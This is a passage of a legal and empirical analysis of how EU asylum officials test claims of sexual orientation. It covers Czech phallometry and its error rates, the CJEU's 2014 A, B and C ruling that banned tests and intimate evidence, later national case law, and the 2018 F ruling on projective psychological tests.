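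The accounts also conflict on what happened to people who refused. The German court understood that refusal ended the application. FRA, relying on the ministry, reported only that refusal could lead officials to question the claim. Either outcome would put pressure on an applicant to take the test, but under the first, an applicant who refused would get no decision on his claim.

### What studies found about accuracy

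Phallometry does detect an average difference between gay and straight men. ORAM, which opposes the test, accepts that both groups respond more strongly to images of the sex that attracts them. But an average difference can be a poor guide to individuals. In Freund's own 1963 study, 25 per cent of gay men showed signs of arousal at heterosexual images, and 9 per cent of straight men could produce a response to homosexual ones. ORAM took these figures from later works, so they are best treated as rough. If they are right, an examiner who failed every man who reacted to heterosexual pornography would fail a quarter of the gay men.

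Procházka, who sometimes uses phallometry with patients confused about their sexuality, estimated that it is about 70 per cent accurate in comfortable conditions and about 40 per cent accurate under stress. Asylum seekers are tested under stress, since their lives may depend on the result. He based his estimates on experience and did not cite a study. Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so the lower figure makes sense only if he counted unclear results as errors.

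Most later research examines whether men who have offended against children are sexually attracted to them. The results don't transfer to sexual orientation, but they give an idea of how the instrument performs. *International overview of phallometric testing for sexual offending behaviour and sexual risk* cites a study in which the volume method correctly cleared 96 per cent of men whose main interest was in adults. *Are There Any Biomarkers for Pedophilia and Sexual Child Abuse?* describes a weaker result from a study of 1,136 participants. Given one offender and one non-offender chosen at random, the test would pick out the offender about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Part of the shortfall may arise because some men who abuse children are not mainly attracted to them, which makes offending an imperfect measure of attraction.

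Probably 20 to 25 per cent of men show no usable response, according to the same review. A more recent paper, *Assessing Pedophilic Sexual Interest*, calls phallometry valid but lists low responding as a weakness. The share could well be higher among asylum seekers, many of whom grew up where pornography is forbidden and now have to watch it under observation. Men who volunteer for such research are also unusual. A 1978 study cited by ORAM found that they reported less guilt, less fear of sex and more sexual experience than men who declined.

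Some men can also cheat the test. In the study of 1,136 participants, 17 per cent of offenders against children could suppress their arousal when researchers told them to. Another study, which ORAM also cites, found that two in five men without sexual convictions could significantly change their normal responses if they had an incentive. Some laboratories film a man's upper body or ask him to describe the images to make sure he is watching, but these checks don't reveal what he is thinking about.

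How hard it would be to cheat depends on the examiner's rule. If an impostor only has to avoid reacting to women, fear may suppress his response. If he must also respond more strongly to men, he has to produce arousal he doesn't feel, which fewer men seem able to do, judging by Freund's figures.

Courts elsewhere had already refused to rely on phallometry to establish guilt. American courts excluded it in sex offence cases because scientists had no accepted standards for it. The Supreme Court of Canada held in 2000 that a technique can be reliable enough to guide therapy without being reliable enough to identify someone as a likely offender. The distinction is sensible because a therapist can notice over the following months that a misleading result doesn't fit the patient, while an asylum office is unlikely to find out about a mistake after it has deported someone.

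### How many of those who fail are genuine

ORAM found no scientific research on phallometry in refugee cases when it reviewed the field in 2010, so nobody knows its error rate in those cases. Even a fairly accurate test would be dangerous, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 100 men take the test, 80 of them are gay, and the test is right for 80 per cent of the gay men and 80 per cent of the straight men. These numbers are illustrative, and the 80 per cent accuracy is higher than Procházka's estimate for comfortable conditions.

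| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine applicants | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| False applicants | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| All applicants | 68 | 32 | 100 |

Of the 32 men who fail, 16 are genuine, so a man who fails is only 50 per cent likely to be lying, even though the test is 80 per cent accurate. Genuine applicants outnumber false ones four to one, so a 20 per cent error rate among them produces as many failures as an 80 per cent detection rate among the false ones. A pass is much more informative, since 64 of the 68 men who pass are genuine.

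If the test were right only 70 per cent of the time, 24 genuine men and 14 false ones would fail, so most refusals would be mistakes. The base rate also matters, as it does for judgments based on manner. If the test were 80 per cent accurate, as before, but only 50 of the 100 men were genuine, 50 men would fail and only 10 of them would be genuine.

### UNHCR's argument

In April 2011 UNHCR published comments setting out the legal case against the Czech practice. UNHCR regards sexual orientation as part of a person's identity and much more than sexual conduct. It therefore argued that an applicant's self-declaration should count as an indication of his orientation, and that an interview should normally provide whatever else is needed. Phallometry measures a physical reaction, which is at best one aspect of sexual orientation.

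UNHCR then argued that the test is degrading. Human rights law prohibits degrading treatment absolutely, so a good purpose can't justify it. The European Court of Human Rights requires a minimum level of severity, which depends partly on how long the treatment lasts and on its physical and mental effects. Treatment can qualify if it arouses feelings of fear, anguish and inferiority capable of humiliating the victim. The victim's sense of humiliation may be enough, even if nobody intended it. Phallometry exposes a man's genitals to inspection for an extended period, examines his most intimate feelings and makes him watch material that he may find obscene. Many asylum seekers come from countries that punish them for those feelings. UNHCR concluded that the practice reaches the minimum level of severity, though in its closing summary it wrote only that phallometry "may amount" to degrading treatment.

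In Toomey v. United Kingdom (1999), by contrast, the European Court of Human Rights decided that phallometry on a British prisoner was not degrading. ORAM argues that the case was different because the prisoner's own lawyer had requested the test, the prisoner could stop at any time, and the test was meant to assess his suitability for treatment. These differences are substantial, but the decision still suggests that phallometry is not always degrading. UNHCR's argument therefore depends heavily on the situation of asylum seekers, and on whether they can really refuse the test.

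The right to privacy is more flexible, because a state may interfere with it if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is proportionate to that aim. UNHCR pointed out that a law must be clear enough for people to foresee how officials will use it. It did not say outright that the Czech code failed this requirement, but an applicant reading a provision about expert opinions would hardly expect it to lead to phallometric testing. UNHCR accepted that checking whether a claim is credible could be a legitimate aim, but it considered the test disproportionate because officials had less intrusive means: an open and non-judgmental interview, information about the applicant's country, and help from organisations that work with gay people there.

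Proportionality is the weaker part of the case against the test. The ministry said it turned to phallometry only after interviews had left doubts, and a better interview doesn't always remove them. Dutch officials have spent years improving their questions and still have no reliable way to judge the answers. If the alternatives can't settle the matter either, being less intrusive doesn't prove that they achieve the same aim. The argument about degrading treatment avoids this problem because it would rule out even a perfectly accurate test.

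UNHCR rejected the ministry's reliance on written consent because applicants did not know enough about the examination and its implications to give informed consent and, more importantly, were under pressure, since refusing could damage their claims. Faltová described the choice her organisation's clients faced as "You have to do this, otherwise we won't believe you." She said they felt awkward and ashamed but went ahead because they feared a longer procedure and possible failure.

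Martin Rozumek, director of the Czech Organization for Aid to Refugees, told The World that his group had represented two men and a woman who wanted to avoid the test. All three eventually took it and received asylum. Even after the test, none would take legal action against the authorities, because they were afraid of losing their claims. A lack of complaints from people in this position is poor evidence that they agreed freely.

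The point about consent has limits. Applicants also attend interviews and hand over letters from lovers because they fear refusal, and nobody concludes that all such evidence is unlawful. An interview doesn't need the applicant's free consent, because questioning people about their claims is an ordinary part of deciding them. The ministry needed consent because the test would otherwise look like an assault, and agreement under threat of deportation can't make the test acceptable.

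### Could a last resort save someone?

Vicenová gave the best defence of the practice. In her account, the applicants' claims looked unreliable, but they came from countries where gay people faced severe punishment or death. Officials could send them home or offer them one more way to support their claims. Some applicants had asked for the test. Those who passed avoided deportation, so abolishing the test, as critics wanted, would have left them worse off.

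This can be true for an individual. A gay man who is about to be refused asylum has good reason to take a humiliating test if it has an 80 per cent chance of saving him, and it would be odd to deny him that chance for the sake of his dignity and then deport him. In the invented example, if officials would otherwise refuse all 100 men, they would wrongly reject 80, and the test would save 64 of them.

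But suppose officials would otherwise accept all 100. They would make 20 mistakes, all false acceptances. With the test they also make 20 mistakes, but 16 are false rejections, which are much worse. The ministry's defence assumes that applicants would be refused without the test, but refusing them was largely the ministry's own choice. Asylum law already provided for giving the benefit of the doubt to applicants whose accounts were credible but could not be proved.

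The ministry could reply that it tested only doubtful applicants, among whom fewer would be genuine. If only 30 of the 100 were gay, accepting everyone would produce 70 false acceptances, while the test would wrongly accept 14 and wrongly reject six. This reply depends on the doubts being well founded, and the publicly known results suggest that they often weren't. Cherveda, Rahim and Karim all received asylum, as did Rozumek's three clients, who may include some of the same people. Novak did not say how many applicants had failed. If nearly everyone passed, either officials had doubted genuine applicants or the test was easy to pass, and neither would support the ministry's argument much.

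Phallometry was also probably not always a last resort. Rahim and Karim had brought a police summons for "amoral behavior". Rozumek said that his two male clients, also Iranians, had police reports of their convictions for "perverse activity" and still had to take the test. The obvious next step was to check whether these papers were authentic. If so, the Iranian authorities already regarded the men as gay, and EU law protected them whether or not they were gay.

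Vicenová complained that neither the Commission nor any other competent body had suggested an alternative. But UNHCR had listed several the month before, including better training for interviewing officials. Like phallometry, none of them would have given the ministry the certainty it wanted.

The ministry still planned to use sexologists. Its spokesman said in May 2011 that phallometry had only supplemented other sexual diagnostic tests, and that the ministry expected to rely on those alone in future. In 2014, the EU Court's judgment in A, B and C prohibited tests to demonstrate homosexuality throughout the EU asylum system.

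## The European Court's 2014 judgment in A, B and C

Czech officials proposed the intimate test themselves, but in the Dutch cases that led the EU Court to ban such tests, the applicants offered the evidence. One man said he was willing to take a test, and another handed over a film of himself having sex with a man. The Court therefore had to decide what officials may accept from a willing applicant, as well as what they may demand.

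### Three refusals in the Netherlands

The Dutch authorities refused A's first application because they did not believe that he was gay. According to the CJEU, he applied again and offered to take a "test" or to perform a homosexual act. The minister refused him again in July 2011, reasoning that the offer did not oblige officials to accept his orientation without assessing it. That is true, since an impostor who expects officials to decline can make the same offer without risk.

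B told officials about a sexual relationship with a friend in his youth and about realising that he was gay. In August 2012 the minister called both accounts vague and perfunctory. B came from a Muslim family and a country that does not accept homosexuality, so the minister thought B should have been able to describe his feelings and how he had come to terms with them.

According to Sharpston, C said in his first asylum application that he had got into trouble at home over a sexual relationship with his employer's daughter. After the authorities refused him, he applied again as a gay man. He said that he had had feelings for men since he was 14 or 15 but could acknowledge them only after leaving his country, and that he had had a sexual relationship with a man in Greece. He also submitted the film. The minister refused him in October 2012 because he had not mentioned his orientation the first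 time, had not explained clearly how he became aware of it, and could not answer questions about Dutch gay rights organisations. The change of story gives some reason for caution, even to an official with no assumptions about gay life, but C's ignorance of Dutch organisations gives almost no reason to doubt him.

A district court dismissed all three appeals, and the men then appealed to the Raad van State, the highest Dutch court for asylum cases. In March 2013 that court asked the EU Court what limits the Qualification Directive and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights place on how officials assess a declared sexual orientation, and whether those limits differ from those for other grounds of persecution. The EU Court interprets the law in response to such questions and the national court then decides the case, so the EU judges never ruled on whether any of the three men was gay.

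### Accepting the declaration or checking it

A and B argued that only the applicant can define his own sexuality. A added that gay people share no general characteristics, so officials have no basis for disagreeing with an applicant. B argued that if his word was not enough, the state should have to prove that he was not gay. Sharpston rejected this because the applicant and the officials are supposed to work towards a common goal in the asylum procedure, which is not a trial. Shifting the burden of proof would also have changed little, since neither the state nor the applicant can prove whether he is gay.

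Every government that took part wanted to keep the power to check an applicant's claimed sexual orientation, and the European Commission and UNHCR agreed that officials may do so. They disagreed about methods. The Czech government argued that officials should start with the least intrusive methods but could use others, with the applicant's consent, if doubts remained. Germany thought that pseudo-medical tests violated human dignity. Belgium said that the directives already took account of privacy, so applicants could not invoke it again to get easier rules.

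The Court held that an applicant identifies his own sexual orientation, which is an aspect of his personal identity, but that officials may assess his declaration like any other. It reached this conclusion because nothing in Article 4 of the directive exempts sexual orientation from the ordinary rules on unsupported statements.

Sharpston also gave the practical reason that states have to find out who needs protection and may refuse those who do not. This reason is strongest for applicants from countries where a person's orientation almost decides the claim. In January 2025 a Belgian court gave refugee status to a man from Togo because his orientation alone put him at risk, whether or not his account of his experiences there was credible. The case appears in *Jurisprudence on LGBTIQ Applicants in International Protection* (2025), a survey by the EU asylum agency (EUAA). If officials also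 had to take the orientation on trust, anyone from Togo could obtain asylum by declaring it. Such a declaration can bring harm to someone whose relatives or neighbours hear of it, but asylum files are confidential, so an impostor risks fairly little.

The Raad van State also asked whether the limits differ between grounds of persecution. Sharpston thought they were the same for every ground, although a convert might rely on freedom of religion where a gay applicant relies on privacy. The Court held that Article 4 covers all claims but that officials must adapt their methods to each kind.

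### The four limits

The Court then set four limits on how officials may assess a declared orientation.

| What officials may not do | Legal basis | How strict the limit is |
|---|---|---|
| Base the assessment only on stereotyped questions | Qualification Directive, Article 4(3)(c); Procedures Directive, Article 13(3)(a) | Stereotypes may still play a part |
| Question applicants in detail about their sexual practices | Charter, Article 7 (private and family life) | Complete ban |
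| Accept sexual acts, "tests" or films of sexual acts as evidence | Charter, Article 1 (human dignity) | Complete ban |
| Disbelieve an applicant merely because he disclosed his orientation late | Qualification Directive, Article 4(3); Procedures Directive, Article 13(3)(a) | Lateness may still play a part |

The two complete bans are also more secure because they rest on the Charter, which the EU legislature must respect even when it rewrites a directive. The limits on stereotypes and late disclosure are easier to get around, because an official who has one bad reason for disbelieving an applicant can comply with the wording by adding a second.

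The ruling on stereotypes came from C's complaint about the questions on Dutch organisations. The directives require officials to consider each applicant's individual position and personal circumstances, and the Court held that an assessment based only on stereotypes cannot do that. An applicant's failure to answer such questions is therefore not enough on its own to disbelieve him. But the Court also wrote that stereotyped questions "may be a useful element" of an assessment.

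The Court dealt with sexual questions in a single paragraph. Officials may interview an applicant about his orientation, but questions about the details of his sexual practices violate his right to respect for private life. The Court did not explain why such questions could never be proportionate. Advocate General Sharpston reasoned that an impostor can easily invent the answers, while the questions may alienate genuine applicants and make them less willing to cooperate. She treated an applicant who volunteers explicit information as a separate case, but thought that officials should remember that such information can't establish his orientation.

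C's claim was doubted because he disclosed his sexual orientation late. The directive lets states ask applicants to submit everything "as soon as possible", but the Court held that an applicant's reluctance to reveal intimate parts of his life does not alone make his claim unbelievable. Under the ruling, Dutch officials could still question C about his employer's daughter.

None of the four limits clearly covers the minister's stated reason for refusing B. Sharpston had addressed that reason, and thought it would be unlawful to disbelieve B solely on the assumption that a gay man from a Muslim family and a hostile country must be able to describe his feelings and how he came to terms with them. The Court considered only the four methods and did not discuss that assumption. If it had adopted Sharpston's view, the Dutch government would have found it much harder to defend the IND's 2015 instruction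 on the process of awareness.

### Why officials may not accept tests or films

The Court refused tests and intimate films because such evidence "does not necessarily have probative value" and would "of its nature" infringe human dignity.

The point about probative value is modest, because a film like C's, which showed him having sex with a man, probably makes it somewhat more likely that the applicant is gay. Most straight men would presumably be more reluctant to make one than most gay men. The Dutch government argued that such images prove only the acts and not the orientation. A straight man might make them for money or a residence permit. If the Court had relied on probative value alone, a government could have returned later with a more accurate test.

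The Court's formal answer to the Raad van State cites only human dignity as the basis for this ban, and dignity doesn't depend on a test's accuracy. This suggests that the ban would apply even to a test that never made a mistake.

Sharpston relied more heavily on the tests' inaccuracy. She argued that homosexuality is not a medical condition, so no medical test can establish it, and that a test which cannot achieve its aim cannot be a proportionate intrusion on privacy. The first inference is weak, because doctors can test for many things that are not illnesses, such as pregnancy or blood group. She was more persuasive about phallometry, pointing out that a man can respond to something he imagines instead of the picture in front of him. But her conclusion that such tests "fail to distinguish between genuine applicants and bogus ones" goes too far, because studies have found an average difference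 in how gay and straight men respond.

The Court's argument from dignity also has a gap. Officials would obviously degrade a man by making him perform a sexual act, but it is less obvious that they degrade C by accepting a film he chose to give them. Someone could reply that respecting C means respecting his choice. The Court's next paragraph offers an answer based on concerns about other applicants.

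### How one person's offer affects everyone else

In paragraph 66 the Court reasoned that accepting such evidence would "incite other applicants to offer the same" and would in practice lead to applicants being required to provide it. The Court didn't explain how this would happen, but an invented example can illustrate it.

Suppose that 800 of 1,000 applicants are genuine, that officials accept intimate films as evidence, and that no impostor is willing to make one. At first, 100 genuine applicants submit films. Of the 900 people without films, 700 are genuine, or 78 per cent, so an official has little reason to count a missing film against them. But the applicants with films win their cases, and others hear about it and submit their own. Once 600 genuine applicants have submitted films, only half of the 400 people without them are genuine. Once 760 have, the share falls to 40 out of 240,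 or 17 per cent. The lack of a film is now strong evidence of lying, even though no official has asked for one. The 40 genuine applicants without films may be the most ashamed or the most devout, or they may have no partner.

Economists call this process unravelling, and it is strongest when the evidence reliably distinguishes genuine applicants from impostors. If impostors made films as readily as gay men, officials could infer nothing from the lack of one. The Court's practical objection that films don't help officials decide therefore applies when films are uninformative, and its other practical objection, that they put pressure on everybody who doesn't want to make one, applies when they are informative.

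Applicants would still feel some pressure to submit films even if officials ignored them, because applicants can't be sure what will persuade an official. The Dutch government told the Court that its officials gave such images no weight, but C had submitted a film anyway. This is a good reason to forbid officials from accepting the evidence rather than just telling them to disregard it.

The same reasoning could also be used to rule out letters from partners, photographs and witnesses, because applicants who have none of these look worse when others bring them, as happened with photographs of Pride marches. Asking a friend for a letter under this pressure can be awkward or even risky, but it is not degrading in the way that filming oneself having sex for an official is. Paragraph 66 therefore depends on a prior judgment that nobody should have to provide a certain kind of evidence. Given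 that judgment, it explains why one person's willingness to provide such evidence doesn't settle whether it should be accepted.

The ban disadvantages someone like A. Officials had disbelieved him, he offered the strongest evidence he could think of, and the Court ruled it out without giving him another way to prove his claim. In *LGBTI asylum-seekers*, a commentary published on the day of the judgment, the legal scholar Peers (2014) nonetheless thought the Court was right not to let applicants waive their privacy, because others would come under pressure to do the same. That seems correct. A state that worries about wrongly refusing A can give him the benefit of the doubt, which puts no pressure on anyone to make a film.

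### Whether consent makes a difference

The Czech government wanted to keep more intrusive methods for applicants who agreed to them. Sharpston answered that a man's consent to a medical test for something that isn't a medical condition cannot repair the violation of his right to personal integrity under Article 3 of the Charter. She said his consent also doesn't make the result more informative or the intrusion on his private life proportionate. She seriously doubted, too, that an applicant, as the vulnerable party, could give fully free and informed consent.

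Sharpston is plainly right about the result, because a test is no more accurate when the subject is willing. Her claim about integrity is harder to defend. Article 3 itself requires free and informed consent in medicine, and a patient's consent is much of what distinguishes surgery from assault, so she has to insist that testing for homosexuality isn't medicine. Her doubt about free consent applies to most applicants, but perhaps not to A, who suggested a test without any official proposing one.

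The Court relied on dignity, which the Charter calls inviolable and protects without mentioning consent, and on the pressure that one person's offer puts on others. It did not discuss consent, but that pressure exists even if A's consent is completely free, so paragraph 66 is a better answer to the Czech government than Sharpston's opinion. Peers would have gone further and held that phallometry is also degrading treatment, which Article 4 of the Charter prohibits.

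### What officials should do instead

Peers was much less happy with the passage in which the Court called stereotyped questions useful. The Court was discussing only questions about gay rights organisations, but he feared that officials would read the passage as approving other assumptions, such as that gay men dislike sport or that lesbians have short hair. An official can't refuse an applicant solely for a wrong answer, but can still count it against the applicant. Sharpston had been stricter, writing that officials should not assume that their questions have "correct" and "incorrect" answers.

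Peers also thought the Court should have endorsed UNHCR's guidelines. UNHCR had offered the judges a "blacklist" of methods that are always unlawful: intrusive sexual questions, medical or pseudo-medical examinations, and demands for evidence such as photographs of sexual acts. Its "grey list" contained practices that become unlawful if officials use them insensitively, such as drawing conclusions from late disclosure, asking general-knowledge questions about gay organisations, and giving the applicant no chance to explain whatever seems unbelievable. Sharpston declined to adopt the lists, partly because she thought the legislature should make general rules of this kind.

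The Court's four limits closely match UNHCR's lists, except that they leave out the applicant's chance to explain. Sharpston had argued that officials who doubt an applicant may breach his right to be heard unless they tell him so, give their reasons and let him respond before they decide. This omission may be more serious than the remark about useful stereotypes, because an honest applicant can often clear up a mistranslation or a wrong date if somebody points it out, but not if he first learns of the doubt in the refusal letter.

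The Court had reasons for not prescribing an interview method, though they don't explain why it called stereotypes useful. The Raad van State had asked an abstract question and supplied little information about the three men, so the judges were poorly placed to design an interview, and no one had a reliable method for them to prescribe. Sharpston proposed that officials stop trying to determine an applicant's orientation and ask instead whether his account is plausible and coherent. This is a real alternative, though it favours people who tell their stories well.

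Others have tried to supply the guidance. Rulings by the EU Court led an association of refugee law judges to hold a workshop in June 2015 on claims based on conversion and homosexuality. *Credibility Assessment in Claims based on Persecution for Reasons of Religious Conversion* (Berlit, Doerig and Storey, 2015), which resulted from the workshop, sets out a practitioners' approach to both kinds of claim. Nearly ten years after the judgment, EUAA (2024) published a practical guide for asylum staff that covers registration, the interview and the legal analysis.

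### How national courts have applied the judgment

National courts have enforced the ban on sexual questions. In February 2020 the Greek appeals authority held that officials had violated an Iranian man's rights to integrity and private life by questioning him in detail about his sexual activities and motives. Sharpston had relied on the same two rights.

Courts have also applied the limit on stereotypes, sometimes more strictly than the EU Court did. Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation held in 2021 that officials can't base a credibility assessment on stereotyped notions of homosexuality or, in particular, on an applicant's failure to answer stereotyped questions. An Estonian appeal court excused a Namibian applicant for knowing little about LGBTIQ groups, because he had good reason to fear arrest at home and not everyone wants to make their orientation public. Applicants can still lose under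 the judgment. In June 2024 the Irish High Court rejected a Ghanaian's appeal because the body that had refused him had taken particular care to avoid stereotypes.

Courts disagree more about the expectation that B failed to meet. A Dutch court ruled in 2021 that officials were wrong to treat a Ugandan applicant's high level of education as a reason to demand a fuller description of his feelings. It added that they should not compare how one applicant describes his orientation with how others describe theirs. In October 2024 a Cypriot court shared the critics' doubts about the model based on difference, stigma, shame and harm, and assessed a bisexual applicant's account by ordinary indicators of credibility instead. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court held in January 2025 that an applicant doesn't have to express himself in terms that fit a "universal" standard of LGBTIQ identity.

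But the EUAA's *Jurisprudence related to LGBTIQ Applicants in International Protection* (2026), which covers rulings up to August 2026, reports that an account can still lose credibility if it seems to lack emotional depth. *(In)credibly queer*, a study of 68 refusals by Finland's immigration service, found that officials most often rejected claims because the applicant's account of his or her orientation was not detailed, consistent or plausible enough. Officials can give those reasons without breaching any of the four limits.

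The judgment has probably helped applicants most when they disclosed their orientation late. In 2023 a Belgian court annulled a decision not to examine the claim of an Iraqi who had first mentioned his orientation in his fifth application and supplied evidence for it in his ninth. The following year it criticised officials for overlooking the shame that a Ugandan woman might feel as a former nun. The EU Court also strengthened this protection in 2021, in the case of an Iraqi who told the Austrian authorities that he was gay only after the refusal of his first claim had become final. It held that a new application can rely on existing facts that the applicant had not mentioned before, and that states may not set a deadline for making one.

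Some courts have begun to say what officials should do. Estonia's Supreme Court held in 2020 that officials can't doubt an applicant for failing to elaborate on matters they never asked about. In February 2025 Austria's Supreme Administrative Court found a lower court's assessment grossly wrong because it had refused to hear the applicant's partner and another witness to his homosexuality. A partner can describe a shared life without giving sexual details, so a partner's testimony is much better corroboration than a film of sexual acts, although it can't help an applicant who has never had a partner. Under a Czech ruling of March 2026, officials who can't gather enough evidence to challenge an applicant's account must treat it as credible.

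These cases come from the EU asylum agency's selection, which is mainly higher-court rulings. Most states do not count asylum claims based on sexual orientation, so nobody can tell how often ordinary decisions follow the judgment.

### The 2024 regulation

The EU legislature has written part of the judgment into the Qualification Regulation of 2024. Recital 42 limits how intrusive questions and examinations about an applicant's orientation and sexual practices may be. The asylum agency traces this recital to A, B and C and to the Court's 2018 ruling on psychologists' reports. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2024/1347* (2025) moved the regulation's starting date from 1 July to 12 June 2026.

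Courts use a recital to interpret a law's articles, but it doesn't create a duty by itself. The complete bans on sexual questions and intimate evidence rest on the Charter, so they apply even without the recital. The recital may be useful mainly because an official who has never read the judgment can find the limits in the regulation. The accompanying Procedures Regulation also requires officials who handle such claims to have suitable training.

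According to the asylum agency, recital 28 repeats that officials should not disbelieve an applicant merely because he didn't mention his orientation at the first opportunity, but the legislature added an exception for applicants who evidently intend only to delay or frustrate their removal. The 2014 judgment contains no such exception. Officials might be tempted to apply it to someone like C, who first said he was gay after the authorities had refused him asylum on other grounds.

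## Personality tests in Hungary and the 2018 judgment in F

The 2014 judgment banned "tests" of homosexuality, but the case concerned sexual evidence. Within a year, Hungarian officials refused asylum to a Nigerian man after a psychologist had him interpret inkblots and draw a person in the rain. The exercises did not involve sex or nudity, so it was unclear whether the ban covered them.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *F v Bevándorlási és Állampolgársági Hivatal* (2018), a man identified as F applied for asylum in Hungary in April 2015 and said at his first interview that he feared persecution because he was gay. The Hungarian asylum office found no fundamental contradictions in his statements, but it rejected his application that October because a psychologist had concluded that it was not possible to confirm his sexual orientation.

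The legal scholars Nuno Ferreira and Denise Venturi stress in ECRE's *Testing the untestable* (2018) that the psychologist failed to confirm that F was gay but did not conclude that he was straight. They also point out that the case contained no reference to Nigerian law, which punishes sex between men with up to 14 years in prison, or with death in northern states that apply sharia. The failure to confirm F's orientation may have had no value as evidence. If a test can't detect sexual orientation, an honest psychologist will fail to confirm anyone's, and an office that treats this as a reason for disbelief will refuse everyone it tests.

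F challenged the refusal in a court in Szeged. He could not show specifically how the tests had violated his rights, and he said that nobody had examined him physically or made him watch pornography. The court consulted Hungary's institute of forensic experts, which found that the methods respected human dignity. The institute also thought that the methods, together with a "suitable exploration" of the issues, could indicate a person's orientation and cast doubt on his statements. The Szeged court considered itself bound by this opinion, but asked the EU Court whether such tests were lawful.

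### Rain, inkblots and photographs

F took three projective tests, in which a person responds to something ambiguous or makes a drawing. The theory is that the response or drawing will reveal feelings and conflicts that the person can't or won't describe.

In the first test, the psychologist asks the applicant to draw a person in the rain. De Bruyckere (2018) explains in *Somewhere Over the Rainbow* that psychologists generally use this test with children and adolescents, and draw conclusions from details such as the size of the umbrella and the position of the figure. The usual theory is that the rain represents stress and the umbrella represents the person's defences against it.

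The Rorschach test uses ten cards with symmetrical inkblots. The person being tested says what each blot looks like, and a psychologist scores the answers on features such as how well they fit the blot's shape and whether they use its colour. Psychologists who use the test believe these scores reveal habits of thought and emotional problems.

The Szondi test has the most direct connection with homosexuality. Léopold Szondi, a Hungarian psychiatrist, devised it in the 1930s using 48 photographs of faces, in six sets of eight. Each set contains one person from each of eight categories. One category is "homosexual", and most of the others are psychiatric diagnoses of the time, such as epilepsy, paranoia and mania. The test-taker picks the two faces he likes most and the two he likes least in each set, and Szondi believed that these choices revealed inherited drives. Officials therefore assessed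 a gay man's claim partly with a test whose inventor had classed homosexuals with the mentally ill. The EU Court's judgment does not include the psychologist's interpretation of F's choices.

### Can these tests identify gay men?

The most direct evidence comes from the American psychologist Evelyn Hooker. In the 1950s she gave the Rorschach and other projective tests to 30 gay men and 30 straight men, matched in pairs by age, education and intelligence. She then showed each pair of Rorschach records to two experts on the test and asked them which man was gay. One expert chose correctly in 17 of the 30 pairs and the other in 18, when guessing would give about 15.

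This sample is too small to rule out that the experts could tell the men apart slightly better than chance. But they had an easier task than F's psychologist, because they knew that exactly one man in each pair was gay. Hooker also had ground truth that asylum offices lack, since her volunteers had no residence permit to gain by lying about their orientation.

Experience with the Rorschach test may not correct an expert's stereotypes. In 1969 the psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman asked clinicians which Rorschach answers they had noticed among gay men. Many named answers such as buttocks or women's clothing, though earlier research had found that these did not indicate homosexuality. The Chapmans then gave untrained students invented records in which these answers were unrelated to homosexuality, and the students reported the same link that the clinicians had. An expert can therefore have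 the same stereotypes as an untrained official and sincerely believe that he learned them from his patients.

The Rorschach does better at some other tasks. *Can the Rorschach be Administered Remotely* describes a large meta-analysis by Joni Mihura and colleagues, which pooled earlier studies of the scores in a popular version of the test. It found good or excellent support for 26 of them, meaning correlations of at least 0.21 (good) or 0.33 (excellent) with independent measures of what they were meant to assess. A correlation of 1 would be perfect. If half of the people tested had some trait and half tested positive for it, a correlation of 0.33 would mean the test classified about two in three correctly. That can be useful to a therapist, but it is a weak basis for deporting someone, and none of these scores measures sexual orientation.

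Critics of the Rorschach have accepted part of this evidence. Howard Garb had called for a moratorium on its use in clinics and courts. *Relationships Between Personality Features and the Rubber Hand Illusion* recounts that he and his colleagues later agreed to withdraw that demand for a group of scores related to cognitive ability. The Szondi test has much less support. In a 2006 poll by John Norcross and colleagues, psychologists rated it among the discredited personality tests.

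Even psychologists who defend the Rorschach fault its use in F's case. After other psychologists cited the case in arguing that the test has no place in legal settings, Meyer, King and Rubin (2023) replied that these critics demanded unrealistic standards, neglected twenty years of research, and relied on a single European case in which the expert had used the Rorschach inappropriately. Gregory Meyer's view of the Hungarian report is more telling because he helped develop a modern scoring system for the test and so has an interest in its reputation.

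### How the Court reached its decision

The Court first found that the Qualification Directive does not prevent officials or courts from consulting experts, and that some expert reports can help without violating anyone's rights. An expert on Nigeria, for example, could describe how gay people live there. The Court also noted that the rule on imputed characteristics sometimes makes it unnecessary to assess an applicant's orientation.

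The Court also held that the asylum authority has to assess the application itself, so it can't base its decision solely on an expert's conclusions or treat them as binding. The same applies to a court that reviews the decision. The Szeged court had therefore been wrong to think that the forensic institute's opinion settled the matter.

Hungary had formally asked for F's consent to the tests, but the Court held that such consent "is not necessarily given freely". An applicant's future depends on the authority that orders the test, and he knows that it may hold a refusal against him. UNHCR had made a similar point about consent to phallometry in 2011. Without free consent, the report was an interference with F's private life, which Article 7 of the EU Charter protects.

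Such an interference must be proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as finding out who needs protection. A report is suitable for that aim only if the expert's methods are sufficiently reliable by the standards of the international scientific community. The Court left national judges to decide whether the methods were reliable enough, but noted that France, the Netherlands and the European Commission had vigorously contested the reliability of the report on F.

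The judges did not wait for an answer, because they considered the interference disproportionate "in any event". They thought it particularly serious because the tests were meant to establish an intimate and essential part of a person's identity. They cited the Yogyakarta Principles, in which human rights experts state that nobody should have to undergo psychological testing because of their sexual orientation. The benefit of the tests was small, since competent interviewers could assess an applicant's statements and the directive lets officials accept coherent and plausible statements without confirmation. The tests could give only an approximate indication of orientation, which was of little use when F had not contradicted himself.

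The legal scholar Federico Ferri agrees with much of this but finds the Court's scientific reasoning weak. In *Assessing Credibility of Asylum Seekers' Statements on Sexual Orientation* (2018), he objects that the Court said it had no power to judge the tests' reliability and then did so anyway, without citing a single scientific study. The press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *An asylum seeker may not be subjected to a psychological test* (2018), describes the reliability of such a report more bluntly than the judgment does, as "at best, only limited". Ferri's criticism is fair, though Hooker's results would have strengthened the Court's conclusion.

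Ferri also suggests that officials might still use projective tests alongside other evidence if they respect the applicant's rights. This is hard to reconcile with the Court's formal answer, which forbids both preparing and using a report based on such tests to check a claimed orientation.

### Why privacy instead of dignity

The Szeged court had asked about human dignity, the basis on which the 2014 judgment prohibited tests and intimate films. Before the Court ruled, Ferreira and Venturi (2017) argued in *Tell me what you see and I’ll tell you if you’re gay* that this prohibition extended beyond physical examinations and arguably covered psychological tests. The Court did not consider dignity, saying it had no need to because it had already found a violation of privacy.

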